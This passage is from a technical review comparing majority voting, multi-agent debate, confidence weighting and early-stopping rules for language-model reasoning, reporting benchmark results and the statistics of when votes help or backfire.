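Personas lowered accuracy in every case, and near-identical ones lowered it most, which suggests that difference itself was not the problem. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a role uses up capacity that a small model needs for the question. Stronger models lost less accuracy, which fits this explanation, but no experiment tested it directly. The content of the personas could also matter. A Zen master persona that speaks in koans is unlikely to help with word problems, and personas suited to the task might do better.

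How different the agents' personas were also had almost no relation to how much the agents disagreed in their first answers. The experiment therefore shows little about what would happen if a persona did lead an agent to a different answer.

Varying the temperature mattered even less. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes where every sample used a temperature of 1.0 with votes where the temperatures were spread between 0.5 and 1.0. Across 92 model-task pairs, the spread lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points on average, which is within the noise. They made this comparison only for votes, but it suggests that the temperature spread in their mixed debates did not determine those results either.

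### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

Raising the temperature doesn't reliably add different answers either. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found that five samples from Qwen2.5-7B contained an average of 1.45 distinct answers at a temperature of 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. At the higher setting, the model often reached the same answer in different words, or even in Chinese or Korean. So they draw ten answers and start the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible.

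If seven of ten samples for the bicycle problem end in 25 and the others in 40, 45 and 5, the five starting answers include all four values and one repeat. This selection helps when the right answer is rare. It raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. But it also discards most of the evidence that a vote relies on. In the bicycle example, the right answer's share falls from 70% to at most 40%.

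Zhu and colleagues prove that varied starting answers improve debate, but the proof assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often. This need not hold in the model of debate where agents only count answers, since selecting for variety can leave fewer right answers to count. To benefit from variety, the agents need some way to tell which answer deserves more weight.

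Stated confidence is meant to provide this. Each agent rates its answer from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trains it to make the ratings match its real accuracy. Leaving out scaling factors, the reward is

$$z \log w + (1-z)\log(1-w),$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that is right 70% of the time earns the most on average by stating 0.7. A second round of training also rewards right answers after the agent has read its peers. During this training, agents began to ignore one another and write only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical".

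In the counting model, each answer now adds its confidence to an agent's count instead of adding one. Suppose an agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and reads three right and two wrong answers. With equal weights, its belief stays at 60%. If the right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.4, its belief rises to

$$\frac{3 + 3 \times 0.8}{5 + 3 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.4} \approx 66\%.$$

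The expected belief therefore rises from round to round, as long as right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones.

The table gives accuracy in percent. All debates used five copies of one model.

| Model | Task | Vote | Plain debate | Varied start | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 90.8 | 84.7 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
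| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 76.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 87.0 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 71.8 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 71.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.3 |

With both changes, debate beat the vote by 2.0 to 3.4 points on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA and by at most half a point on MMLU. Varied starts alone raised Qwen's debate score on CommonsenseQA by 10.9 points. This gain is surprisingly large, because selecting for variety added only 0.16 distinct answers per question across all the benchmarks. In ordinary debates, the variety of the starting answers also correlated only weakly with the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

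Some of the improvement comes from training agents to use their peers' answers. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to choose the best answer without rewarding them for stating confidence accurately. Starting from varied answers, these Llama agents scored 89.1% on GSM8K and 74.7% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as with the confidence reward. The reward made more difference for Qwen agents, which scored only 89.3% and 77.6% without it.

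The vote counted only five answers, while a debate with a varied start drew ten and then had five agents revise over four more turns, for about 30 answers in all. Debate that used confidence also needed additional training. More votes might not have closed the gap on GSM8K, where the same Qwen model gained little beyond ten samples in the tests by Li and colleagues. But the baseline vote in the study by Zhu and colleagues may have been weak. In *Debate or Vote*, a plain five-answer vote with that model scored 94.0% on GSM8K and 83.0% on CommonsenseQA, slightly above Zhu and colleagues' combined method. The questions and prompts differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would add up the trained agents' stated confidence over about 30 independent answers, without discussion.

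## When the most common answer is wrong

As more reasoning paths are sampled, the majority vote converges on the model's most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. Supporters of debate hope to fix this, because an agent that reads a sound argument can give up a popular mistake. The room for improvement depends on how often the model's most likely answer is wrong and how strongly its wrong answers agree.

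### The same 30%, two outcomes

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts. If the other 70% are split evenly among seven wrong answers, each comes up 10% of the time, and the right answer is the most likely one. If the other 70% all give the same wrong answer, that answer is 40 percentage points more likely than the right one. The table gives the chance that a vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

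| Where the wrong answers fall | One attempt | 5 votes | 9 votes | 41 votes | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on seven values | 30% | 43.4% | 54.7% | about 93% | 100% |
| All on one value | 30% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the first case as a reason to vote even with a model that is usually wrong. The guide also lists accuracy that rises steadily with more votes as a general property of voting, but the second row is a counterexample. The outcome depends on the right answer's lead over the most common wrong answer, which is 20 points in the first row and minus 40 in the second. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* points out that when most questions in a test set have a positive lead, larger votes can seem to help on every question, which hides the ones on which they do worse.

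On a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question, the score can rise and then fall as the vote includes more attempts. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, and each question has only one possible wrong answer. One attempt scores 65% on average, a vote over five scores 69%, and a vote over 41 scores about 63%. By then, accuracy on the easy questions has no room left to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones is still falling. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found such curves in practice and explained them by this mix of easy and hard questions.

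In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work out how much agreement is enough to rule out a wrong winner. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than $1/L$ of a model's errors on a question, then no wrong answer can have a probability above $1/L$, and any answer with a higher probability must be right. In the first row of the table $L$ is 7, so any answer with a probability above about 14% must be right, while in the second row $L$ is 1, so no amount of agreement can rule out a wrong winner.

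To measure $L$, they asked three vision models questions about charts, with each chart redrawn in eight styles. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, so the safe level of agreement was 67% to 75% for a typical case and higher for half the cases. Errors on these questions were much closer to the second row than to the first. Measuring $L$ also requires an answer key, so a user can't do it for a new question.

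### What a record of right and wrong leaves out

Researchers often store only whether each sampled answer was right. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show that this record is of little use for predicting whether a vote will be right. In their illustration, a pool holds 20 answers to one question, eight of them right, and a vote counts nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

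The uncertainty is also large for real answers. Gui and colleagues examined 80 stored answers to each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice set on graduate-level subjects. For recent open reasoning models, knowing only whether each answer was right or wrong let them narrow the accuracy of a nine-answer vote to a range 16 to 33 percentage points wide. With the full answers, they could calculate the accuracy exactly, and it was 66.0% for the strongest model.

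Voting can help more when the wrong answers are split among several options, as two older pools of answers from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 show. StrategyQA has only one wrong option, so the right answer normally needs more than half of the valid votes to win. Single answers were right 71.2% of the time and nine-answer votes 77.7%. On Ruin Names, a multiple-choice task about humorous edits to names, single answers were right 49.7% of the time and nine-answer votes 76.6%. The right answer got more than half of the nine votes in only 51.4% of draws, so about a quarter of the time it won with four votes or fewer.

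Part of that second gain came from ignoring unusable answers, not from reasoning errors being scattered. Many of the stored answers matched none of the options, and the program left them out of the vote. When Gui and colleagues instead counted them as votes for one shared wrong answer, the vote's accuracy on Ruin Names fell to 61.4%. Voting still raised accuracy by almost 12 points, but that was less than half of the original gain.

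### Most questions harmed, the average slightly up

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna measured how often voting backfires on a question, meaning that a vote over 64 answers is less likely to be right than a single answer. The test used all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and two small models that don't reason at length, with 64 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
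|---|---|---|
| Questions that backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question (points) | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question (points) | 66 | 70 |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average for both models. This is possible because voting can't lower accuracy on a question by more than the model's original accuracy on it. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on each of seven questions and 60% of the time on each of three others, and its wrong answers to any one question are all the same. Voting over many samples lowers accuracy by 10 points on each of the seven and raises it by 40 points on each of the three. Accuracy falls on 70% of the questions, but the average rises from 25% to 30%.

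The backfire rate counts a one-point loss the same as a 47-point loss, so it measures how common harm is but not how serious. Someone who wants the highest score on a whole test needs the average. The backfire rate matters more to a user with one hard question, who may assume that a larger vote is at least as safe as a single answer.

The rate also needs a baseline. A model that guesses among four options, with slight preferences unrelated to the right answer, would favor a wrong option on about three-quarters of the questions. A large enough vote would backfire on all of these, while average accuracy stayed at 25%. Llama 3 scored only slightly above chance, so its 65.7% is less surprising than it looks, and the result for Qwen is more informative.

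Bahuguna set a threshold of one-third for the backfire rate before examining 151 of the questions. The rates on those questions were 60.3% and 65.6%, and Qwen's average accuracy on them stayed at 31.8%. Chemistry had the highest backfire rate for both models, at 67% and 69%. Signals that take little compute, such as the level of agreement, did not identify the harmful cases well enough to improve on always voting.

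A stable preference for one wrong answer seems to explain most of this agreement on errors. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated which wrong answers a model prefers on each question, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the results with held-out runs. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 answers came from a different sampling set-up, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models. In either case, drawing more samples mostly makes the preference clearer.

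### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

Bahuguna could not test models that reason at length because their outputs exceeded the budget. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without an extended chain of thought. A setting switches between the modes without changing the model's weights, so differences in training or size can't explain the results. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

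The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the particular wrong answer $a$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If four of six wrong answers are 40 and the other two are 45, then $C$ is $(4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1)/(6 \times 5)$, or about 47%. $C$ is 100% when all wrong answers match and 0% when all differ. The table gives the average $C$ over questions with at least two wrong answers. AMC is another American mathematics contest.

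| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.9% | 50.9% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| AIME | 14.1% | 26.3% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| AMC | 21.8% | 25.3% | 16.3% | 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.1% | 74.8% | 59.0% | 77.1% |

The chance rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13.3 points. If the setting made no difference, all ten would rise about once in 1,000 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they involve only two models. Several of the individual differences are uncertain, so the main evidence is their consistent direction.

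The two columns for each model may not be directly comparable, because they average over different questions. A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and those it still gets wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes had produced at least two wrong answers. Nine comparisons had enough such questions, and the chance rose in all nine, by a median of 12.4 points.

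On questions with open answers, reasoning also made the models' answers less varied. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 522 distinct answers on MATH-500 without reasoning and 339 with it. On GPQA Diamond, the model chose from the same four options in both modes. If its errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong options, two wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. They matched more often than that even without reasoning, so the model already favored particular wrong options, and it favored them more strongly when it reasoned.

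### Why the gain from voting hardly changed

Voting should help less if wrong answers coincide more often, but on MATH-500, going from one answer to eight closed about the same share of the gap to 100% accuracy for four reasoning models (25.0%) as for four models without reasoning (24.9%). (These groups include the two modes of each Qwen3 model.) The reasoning models gained fewer points on average, 1.1 against 3.5, because they started much closer to 100%. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it, closing a little under a third of the gap in both modes. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting closed more of the gap for the reasoning models, 16.3% against 9.1%.

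Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes errors coincide, which hurts a vote on questions the model mostly gets wrong, but also leaves far fewer such questions. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. For the smaller model on AIME, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0%.

On questions where only a minority of samples were right, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The lower rate for reasoning models fits the theory, but the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low, so most of the accuracy gain from voting must come from questions the model usually gets right, where correct answers outnumber the occasional errors whether or not those errors match. This is probably why a sizable change in how often errors match had so little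 effect on the overall gain.

### Can confidence rescue a minority answer?

A vote could overcome a popular mistake if right answers counted for more than wrong ones. In the example with a single wrong value at 70%, a right answer would need more than 7/3 times the weight of a wrong one. A smaller extra weight could still reduce the number of samples needed on questions where the right answer already leads. For example, when each attempt is right 60% of the time and there is one rival, a plain vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right answers count double, the vote needs only nine.

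Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used this calculation to motivate a weighted vote. After each solution, the model judges whether it is correct by writing 0 or 1, and the probability it gives to 1 becomes the confidence $c_i$. The vote then uses the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$, which is separate from the sampling temperature, controls how much confidence matters. A very large $T$ gives a plain vote, and a very small $T$ picks the single most confident solution.

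Across nine open models and four benchmarks, a plain vote needed an average of 18.6 samples to match the weighted vote with ten, so weighting saved 46% of the samples. When both methods used the same number of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.6% with five and 1.1% with ten. These are relative gains, so with ten samples a score of 80% would rise to about 80.9%. The saving is large despite the small gain because accuracy rises so slowly after the first few samples that a plain vote needs many more to make up one point.

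Althoubi tested seven kinds of weighting on eight models and five benchmarks, or 280 combinations, and found no reliable gain. After a correction for the number of tests, weighting was not significantly better than a plain vote for any combination. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If exactly one of the two was right in each of these cases, weighting gained about 0.2 percentage points overall.

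A small real gain would fit both studies' results, even though their conclusions conflict. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested about 17,000 questions per model, enough to detect a gain of one point. Althoubi's benchmarks had between 83 and 500 questions each, so a gain that small could easily go undetected. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tuned $T$ for each model on separate questions, and without this rescaling the saving dropped from 46% to 32%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a small gain on TriviaQA, where a plain vote over 16 samples scored 78.6% and a weighted vote 79.1%, although at least one sample was right on 87.2% of the questions.

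Weighting votes by confidence gains so little partly because confidence often distinguishes easy questions from hard ones but not right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Suppose a model gives every answer to an easy question a confidence of 95% and every answer to a hard one 5%. Its confidence could match its accuracy perfectly and still have no effect on any vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore paired right and wrong answers to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. With their best confidence signal, it did in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

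Bahuguna found worse results on Qwen2.5-7B. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically wrote that sample's option letter with odds of at least 780 million to one over the next most likely option. High confidence was somewhat more common among right answers than wrong ones across the whole benchmark, but not among answers to the same question. The reasoning has apparently already determined the answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability shows little about whether the reasoning was sound.

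Testing the reasoning itself gives a more promising signal. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a program cuts off each solution partway, has the model finish it again and gives more weight to answers that reappear. For questions with two possible answers, the paper proves that this improves on a plain vote if right answers reappear more often than wrong ones, which they did across the models and benchmarks tested. The method can help where a plain vote fails, but the model has to generate the extra endings.

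### Less to gain on strong models

Confidence weighting and larger votes matter less when a single reasoning path nearly always gives the right answer. Loo tested votes over 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 reasoning paths with Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite used about 20 times the tokens with 20 paths and gained 0.4 points, or one question out of the 250 it was tested on.

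Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one path to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The first two extra paths per problem yielded one more right answer for about every 170 additional solutions, while the next 12 yielded one for about every 3,000. Loo concludes that self-consistency should be reserved for problems a model doesn't reliably solve in one attempt, and these figures support that advice.

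Newer open models also gain little from extra votes on harder questions. When Gui and colleagues raised the number of votes from nine to 17 on SuperGPQA, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, although the models still got between a third and three-fifths of the questions wrong. By then the most common answer had largely stopped changing, and it was often wrong, so gains can shrink for reasons other than high accuracy.

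Extended reasoning can also score higher than voting while using fewer tokens. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, one answer with extended reasoning from the smaller Qwen3 model took about 5,300 tokens and scored 94.8%. A vote over eight answers without it took about 9,600 tokens and scored 89.4%.

### What this means for debate

A debate starts from the same answers that a vote would count. Suppose three agents debate the question on which the right answer has a 30% chance and one wrong value has 70%. In 34% of debates, no agent starts with the right answer. In another 44%, one agent has it and must persuade the other two. The right answer starts with a majority in only 22% of debates. Debate could improve a lot on the vote here, but nearly all of the improvement would have to come from agents that go against the majority.

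*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories about whether debate moves agents towards the right answer. The counting model from *Debate or Vote* predicts that, on average, it does not. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat the first vote if a correct answer is present at the start and several other conditions hold. In the example, a correct answer is present in 66% of debates. The theories make different assumptions about how agents respond to one another, so only experiments can show which is closer to real debates.

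Direct evidence is limited, since neither Bahuguna nor Althoubi ran any debates. Their results suggest how often agents would start from a wrong majority, but not how often discussion would overturn it. *Who Convinced Whom?* compared debates with votes over the same three first answers and found only a limited improvement from debate. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), debate rarely reversed a wrong majority, although these reversals contributed most to its accuracy. Althoubi's findings also indicate that when copies of a reasoning model are wrong, their answers are more likely to match, so an agent that starts out right may more often face peers who agree on the same mistake.

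New evidence may help more than further discussion among copies of the same model. Ma and Zhang found that more reasoning from the same model rarely changed a voted answer. They also had the model write eight programs for each contest problem, ran them, and replaced the voted answer only when at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and overturned no correct ones. Running a program gives the model a result it could not get by rereading its own reasoning, but the experiment did not separate the effect of running the programs from other possible causes.

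Bringing in a different model corrected more errors, up to nine per 100 when that model was the more accurate one. But when either of two stronger models helped the weakest, the combination still scored below a plain vote over the stronger model's eight answers. Different models can also share popular mistakes. Bahuguna cites tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, where each answered about nine in ten correctly. Both were consistently wrong on the same questions 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. On such questions, a debate between the two would probably begin with both agents wrong.

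## Choosing between a vote and a debate for each question

Voting and debate score within a few points of each other on average, but they often get different questions right. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested both on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a set in which each answer depends on several facts from long passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, a vote over three answers was right on 40.3% of the questions and a debate on 43.7%, but at least one of the two was right on 56.0%. Always choosing the better method for each question would therefore beat debate alone by about 12 points.

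Combining the methods is attractive because a program can draw a few answers, stop if they agree, and use more computation only if they don't. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a simple version, in which an odd number of agents answer independently and the program returns any answer that more than half of them give. If there is none, the agents debate until a majority forms. *HCP-MAD* (2026) adds a rule for ending a stalled debate. If two agents keep repeating their own answers, or keep swapping them, the program passes the question to a later stage.

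*Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B did better on StrategyQA when it debated only the questions on which its first answer had low confidence than when it debated every question or none, both of which scored 70.74%.

### Stopping a vote early

The cheapest version involves no debate at all. In *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues draw answers one at a time. After each one, the program estimates the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead of the runner-up if sampling went on forever. With $v_1$ votes for the leader and $v_2$ for the runner-up, and every split between them equally likely beforehand, this probability is

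$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}.$$

Sampling stops when it passes 95%, or after 40 answers. Suppose the samples for the bicycle problem arrive in this order:

| Answer drawn | 25 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for 25 and for 40 | 1–0 | 2–0 | 2–1 | 3–1 | 4–1 | 5–1 | 6–1 |
| Probability that the lead holds | 75.0% | 87.5% | 68.8% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 96.5% |

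The program stops after the seventh answer and returns 25. If the first four answers had agreed, the probability would have reached 96.9% and the program would have stopped after the fourth.

With GPT-3.5, this rule needed an average of 10 answers instead of 40, and average accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. The weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7 answers because its samples agreed less often. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) still uses the rule, alongside a check on whether a solution in words and one written as a program reach the same answer.

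Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use a simpler rule in *Escape Sky-high Cost*. They draw answers in groups of five (eight on MATH) and stop as soon as all the answers in a group match. The model can generate the answers within a group in parallel, so this takes less time than checking after every answer.

| Model | Task | Full vote (%) | Early stopping (%) | Average answers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
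| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 89.29 | 89.29 | 8.0 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 87.18 | 87.18 | 9.3 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | MATH | 60.32 | 60.32 | 42.4 of 64 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 21.75 | 21.74 | 31.2 of 40 |
| Llama 2 7B | MATH | 7.68 | 7.68 | 62.5 of 64 |

Early stopping barely changes accuracy, but it saves almost no computation when the model is weak or the problems are hard. It also preserves the full vote's mistakes. If a model gives one wrong value 70% of the time and the right one 30%, its first four answers all agree on the wrong value in 24% of cases and on the right one in less than 1%. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore expect their method to fail wherever self-consistency fails.

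### Three votes as a guide to debate

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi use disagreement to decide when to debate. The model answers three times, and the program computes the entropy of the votes,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of votes for answer $a$. Entropy is 0 if all three answers agree, about 0.92 for a two-to-one split and about 1.58 if all three differ. The program starts a debate only above 1, which means only when all three differ. Two agents then answer, criticize each other and close, and a moderator decides. The rule needs no training data.

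On MuSiQue, this rule raised Llama's accuracy from 40.3% with a plain vote to 45.0%, using debate on 25% of the questions. It raised Ministral 3 8B's accuracy from 49.0% to 50.7%, using debate on 31%. The gains over the better of always voting and always debating were only 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, and both could be due to chance.

A debate takes seven model calls and a vote takes three, so the rule needs about 4.7 calls per question for Llama. At the paper's prices, that costs about 60% more than voting alone. (The paper's own estimate of 3.6 calls doesn't fit its debate rate.)

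The table counts the questions on which debate corrected a wrong vote or spoiled a right one.

| The three votes | Llama: questions | Helped | Harmed | Ministral: questions | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 47 | 37 | 300 | 27 | 33 |

Llama's 47 wins and 37 losses nearly cancel, and Ministral has more losses than wins. Debate does little harm to Llama's results when all three votes differ. But the rule misses 31 of Llama's 47 wins because it never sends a question to debate when at least two votes agree. Seventeen of those wins followed a unanimous vote, but sending every unanimous question to debate would not help, since it would also bring 18 losses. The votes are unanimous in both cases, so no rule that uses only the votes can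 separate these wins from the losses.

Debate can therefore be safe on a question without being useful. If the vote and the debate both end in a wrong answer, the debate did no harm but wasted computation. When all three answers differed, debate was safe largely because the vote was rarely right to begin with. The vote was right on only about 12 of Llama's 74 such questions and 18 of Ministral's 93. Debate turned about half of those 18 right answers into wrong ones, compared with about a ninth of Ministral's right answers after unanimous votes.

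The comparison with voting has two weaknesses. Each method had a limit of 960 tokens per question, but Llama's three votes typically used a total of 26, and its debates used 518. Most voters must have answered with almost no reasoning, so some of debate's gain may come from writing out the steps. The experiment also lacks a control that uses the extra seven calls for more independent answers. A larger vote might produce a majority when the first three answers all differ.

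Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also tried to find which unanimous votes were mistaken by asking Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to keep or change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including 66 that were right. It may tend to change its answers when criticized, or the prompt's wording may have caused the changes. Either way, its replies are useless for deciding when to debate.

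### Signs of hesitation in one answer

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) also uses self-criticism but doesn't rely on the model's verdict. One agent solves the question, argues for a plausible alternative, then chooses an answer and rates its confidence in both sides. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as its readability, the type of question, and words that hedge or mark a contrast. A small neural network combines these with the stated confidence into a score, and a low score triggers a debate among three agents.

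Fan and colleagues trained the network on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and GQA, a set of questions about images, and tested it on six other benchmarks. The training labels recorded whether the single answer was right, not whether a debate would fix it, so the network learns to spot errors. The researchers expect that debate can repair the errors the model makes hesitantly.

The table shows results with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the three text benchmarks. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams. The token counts include both input and output.

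| Benchmark | One answer (%) | Vote over five (%) | Debate on every question (%) | iMAD (%) | Tokens, vote | Tokens, iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 3,482 | 1,300 |
| MMLU | 86.8 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 3,772 | 1,010 |
| GSM8K | 71.3 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 3,622 | 1,025 |

On three sets of questions about images, iMAD beat the vote by between 1.1 and 4.6 points.

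Good selection can add a lot on GSM8K. Debating every problem corrected the answer on 19.1% of them and introduced an error on 14.0%. iMAD debated only about 22% of the problems, but it still corrected 16.2% of the full set and introduced errors on only 2.7%. On MMLU, it made only about half of the possible corrections. Fan and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and confident, so the network has few signs of error to detect.

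The 71.3% score is surprisingly low for this model on GSM8K. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a single Gemini 2.0 Flash agent scored 88.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of the same problems. Fan and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. Cut-off solutions could be easy for a network to detect and for a debate to repair.

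The vote may also have been weak. It may have sampled its answers at a temperature of 0, as in the test by Liang and colleagues, and such answers vary little. Voting beat a single answer by only 0.1 and 0.2 points on two of the image benchmarks, which would fit this explanation. iMAD's lead over voting is therefore less certain than its lead over debating every question.

### Letting the minority win

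*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a classifier after the debate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer a question, revise their answers twice and vote. If the vote splits two to one, the classifier decides whether to use the lone agent's answer instead of the majority's.

The classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, uses 22 features of the finished debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, including how often they endorsed each side and whether the minority held its position throughout. Four describe the votes, and the other eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning, made without seeing the correct answer. He and colleagues trained the classifier on 686 split votes from 1,754 questions in six benchmarks, with the correct answers as labels. The minority was right in 175 of those votes. They used cross-validation, so the classifier was never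 tested on a debate it had trained on.

The classifier overturned 39 votes correctly and nine wrongly, which raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76.0%. GPT-4o did much worse when it read the debates and ruled on them directly, overturning 70 votes correctly and 94 wrongly. This suggests the classifier succeeds partly by overturning few votes.

The gain ranged from 8.0 points on GSM8K to 0.3 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the classifier overturned only one vote. On CommonsenseQA, the classifier made three correct reversals and two wrong ones, for a gain of 0.4 points. GSM8K accounted for 11 of the 39 correct reversals, but the vote scored only 70.8% there, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.6% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. As with iMAD, the largest gain came where the baseline was suspiciously low. Without GSM8K, the overall gain would fall from 1.7 to 1.2 points.

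He and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold gave a gain of 1.1 points. They compared the classifier only with a vote after debate, not with a vote over independent answers, and they didn't report how many tokens the method used. It must use many, since every question needs nine answers from three models before the classifier can be applied, and each split vote then needs GPT-4o's ratings.

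### Signals that did not find the harmful votes

The main objection to selection comes from Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, where a vote over 64 answers lowered accuracy on most GPQA Diamond questions for two small models. Choosing the best number of votes for each question could have raised accuracy roughly 10 to 14 points above that of a single answer, so Bahuguna tested whether signals that take little compute could guide that choice.

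One rule draws eight answers and returns the most common one if at least three-quarters agree. Otherwise it takes a vote over 64.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always 64 answers | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy, agreement rule | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Average answers used by the rule | 40.4 | 45.6 |

The rule used about a third fewer samples without improving accuracy, and none of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better than a fixed vote. Even when at least three-quarters of a model's samples agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna describes Aggarwal and colleagues' rule as essentially the same but tested on easier questions. Both rules save computation, but neither identifies the questions on which voting does harm.

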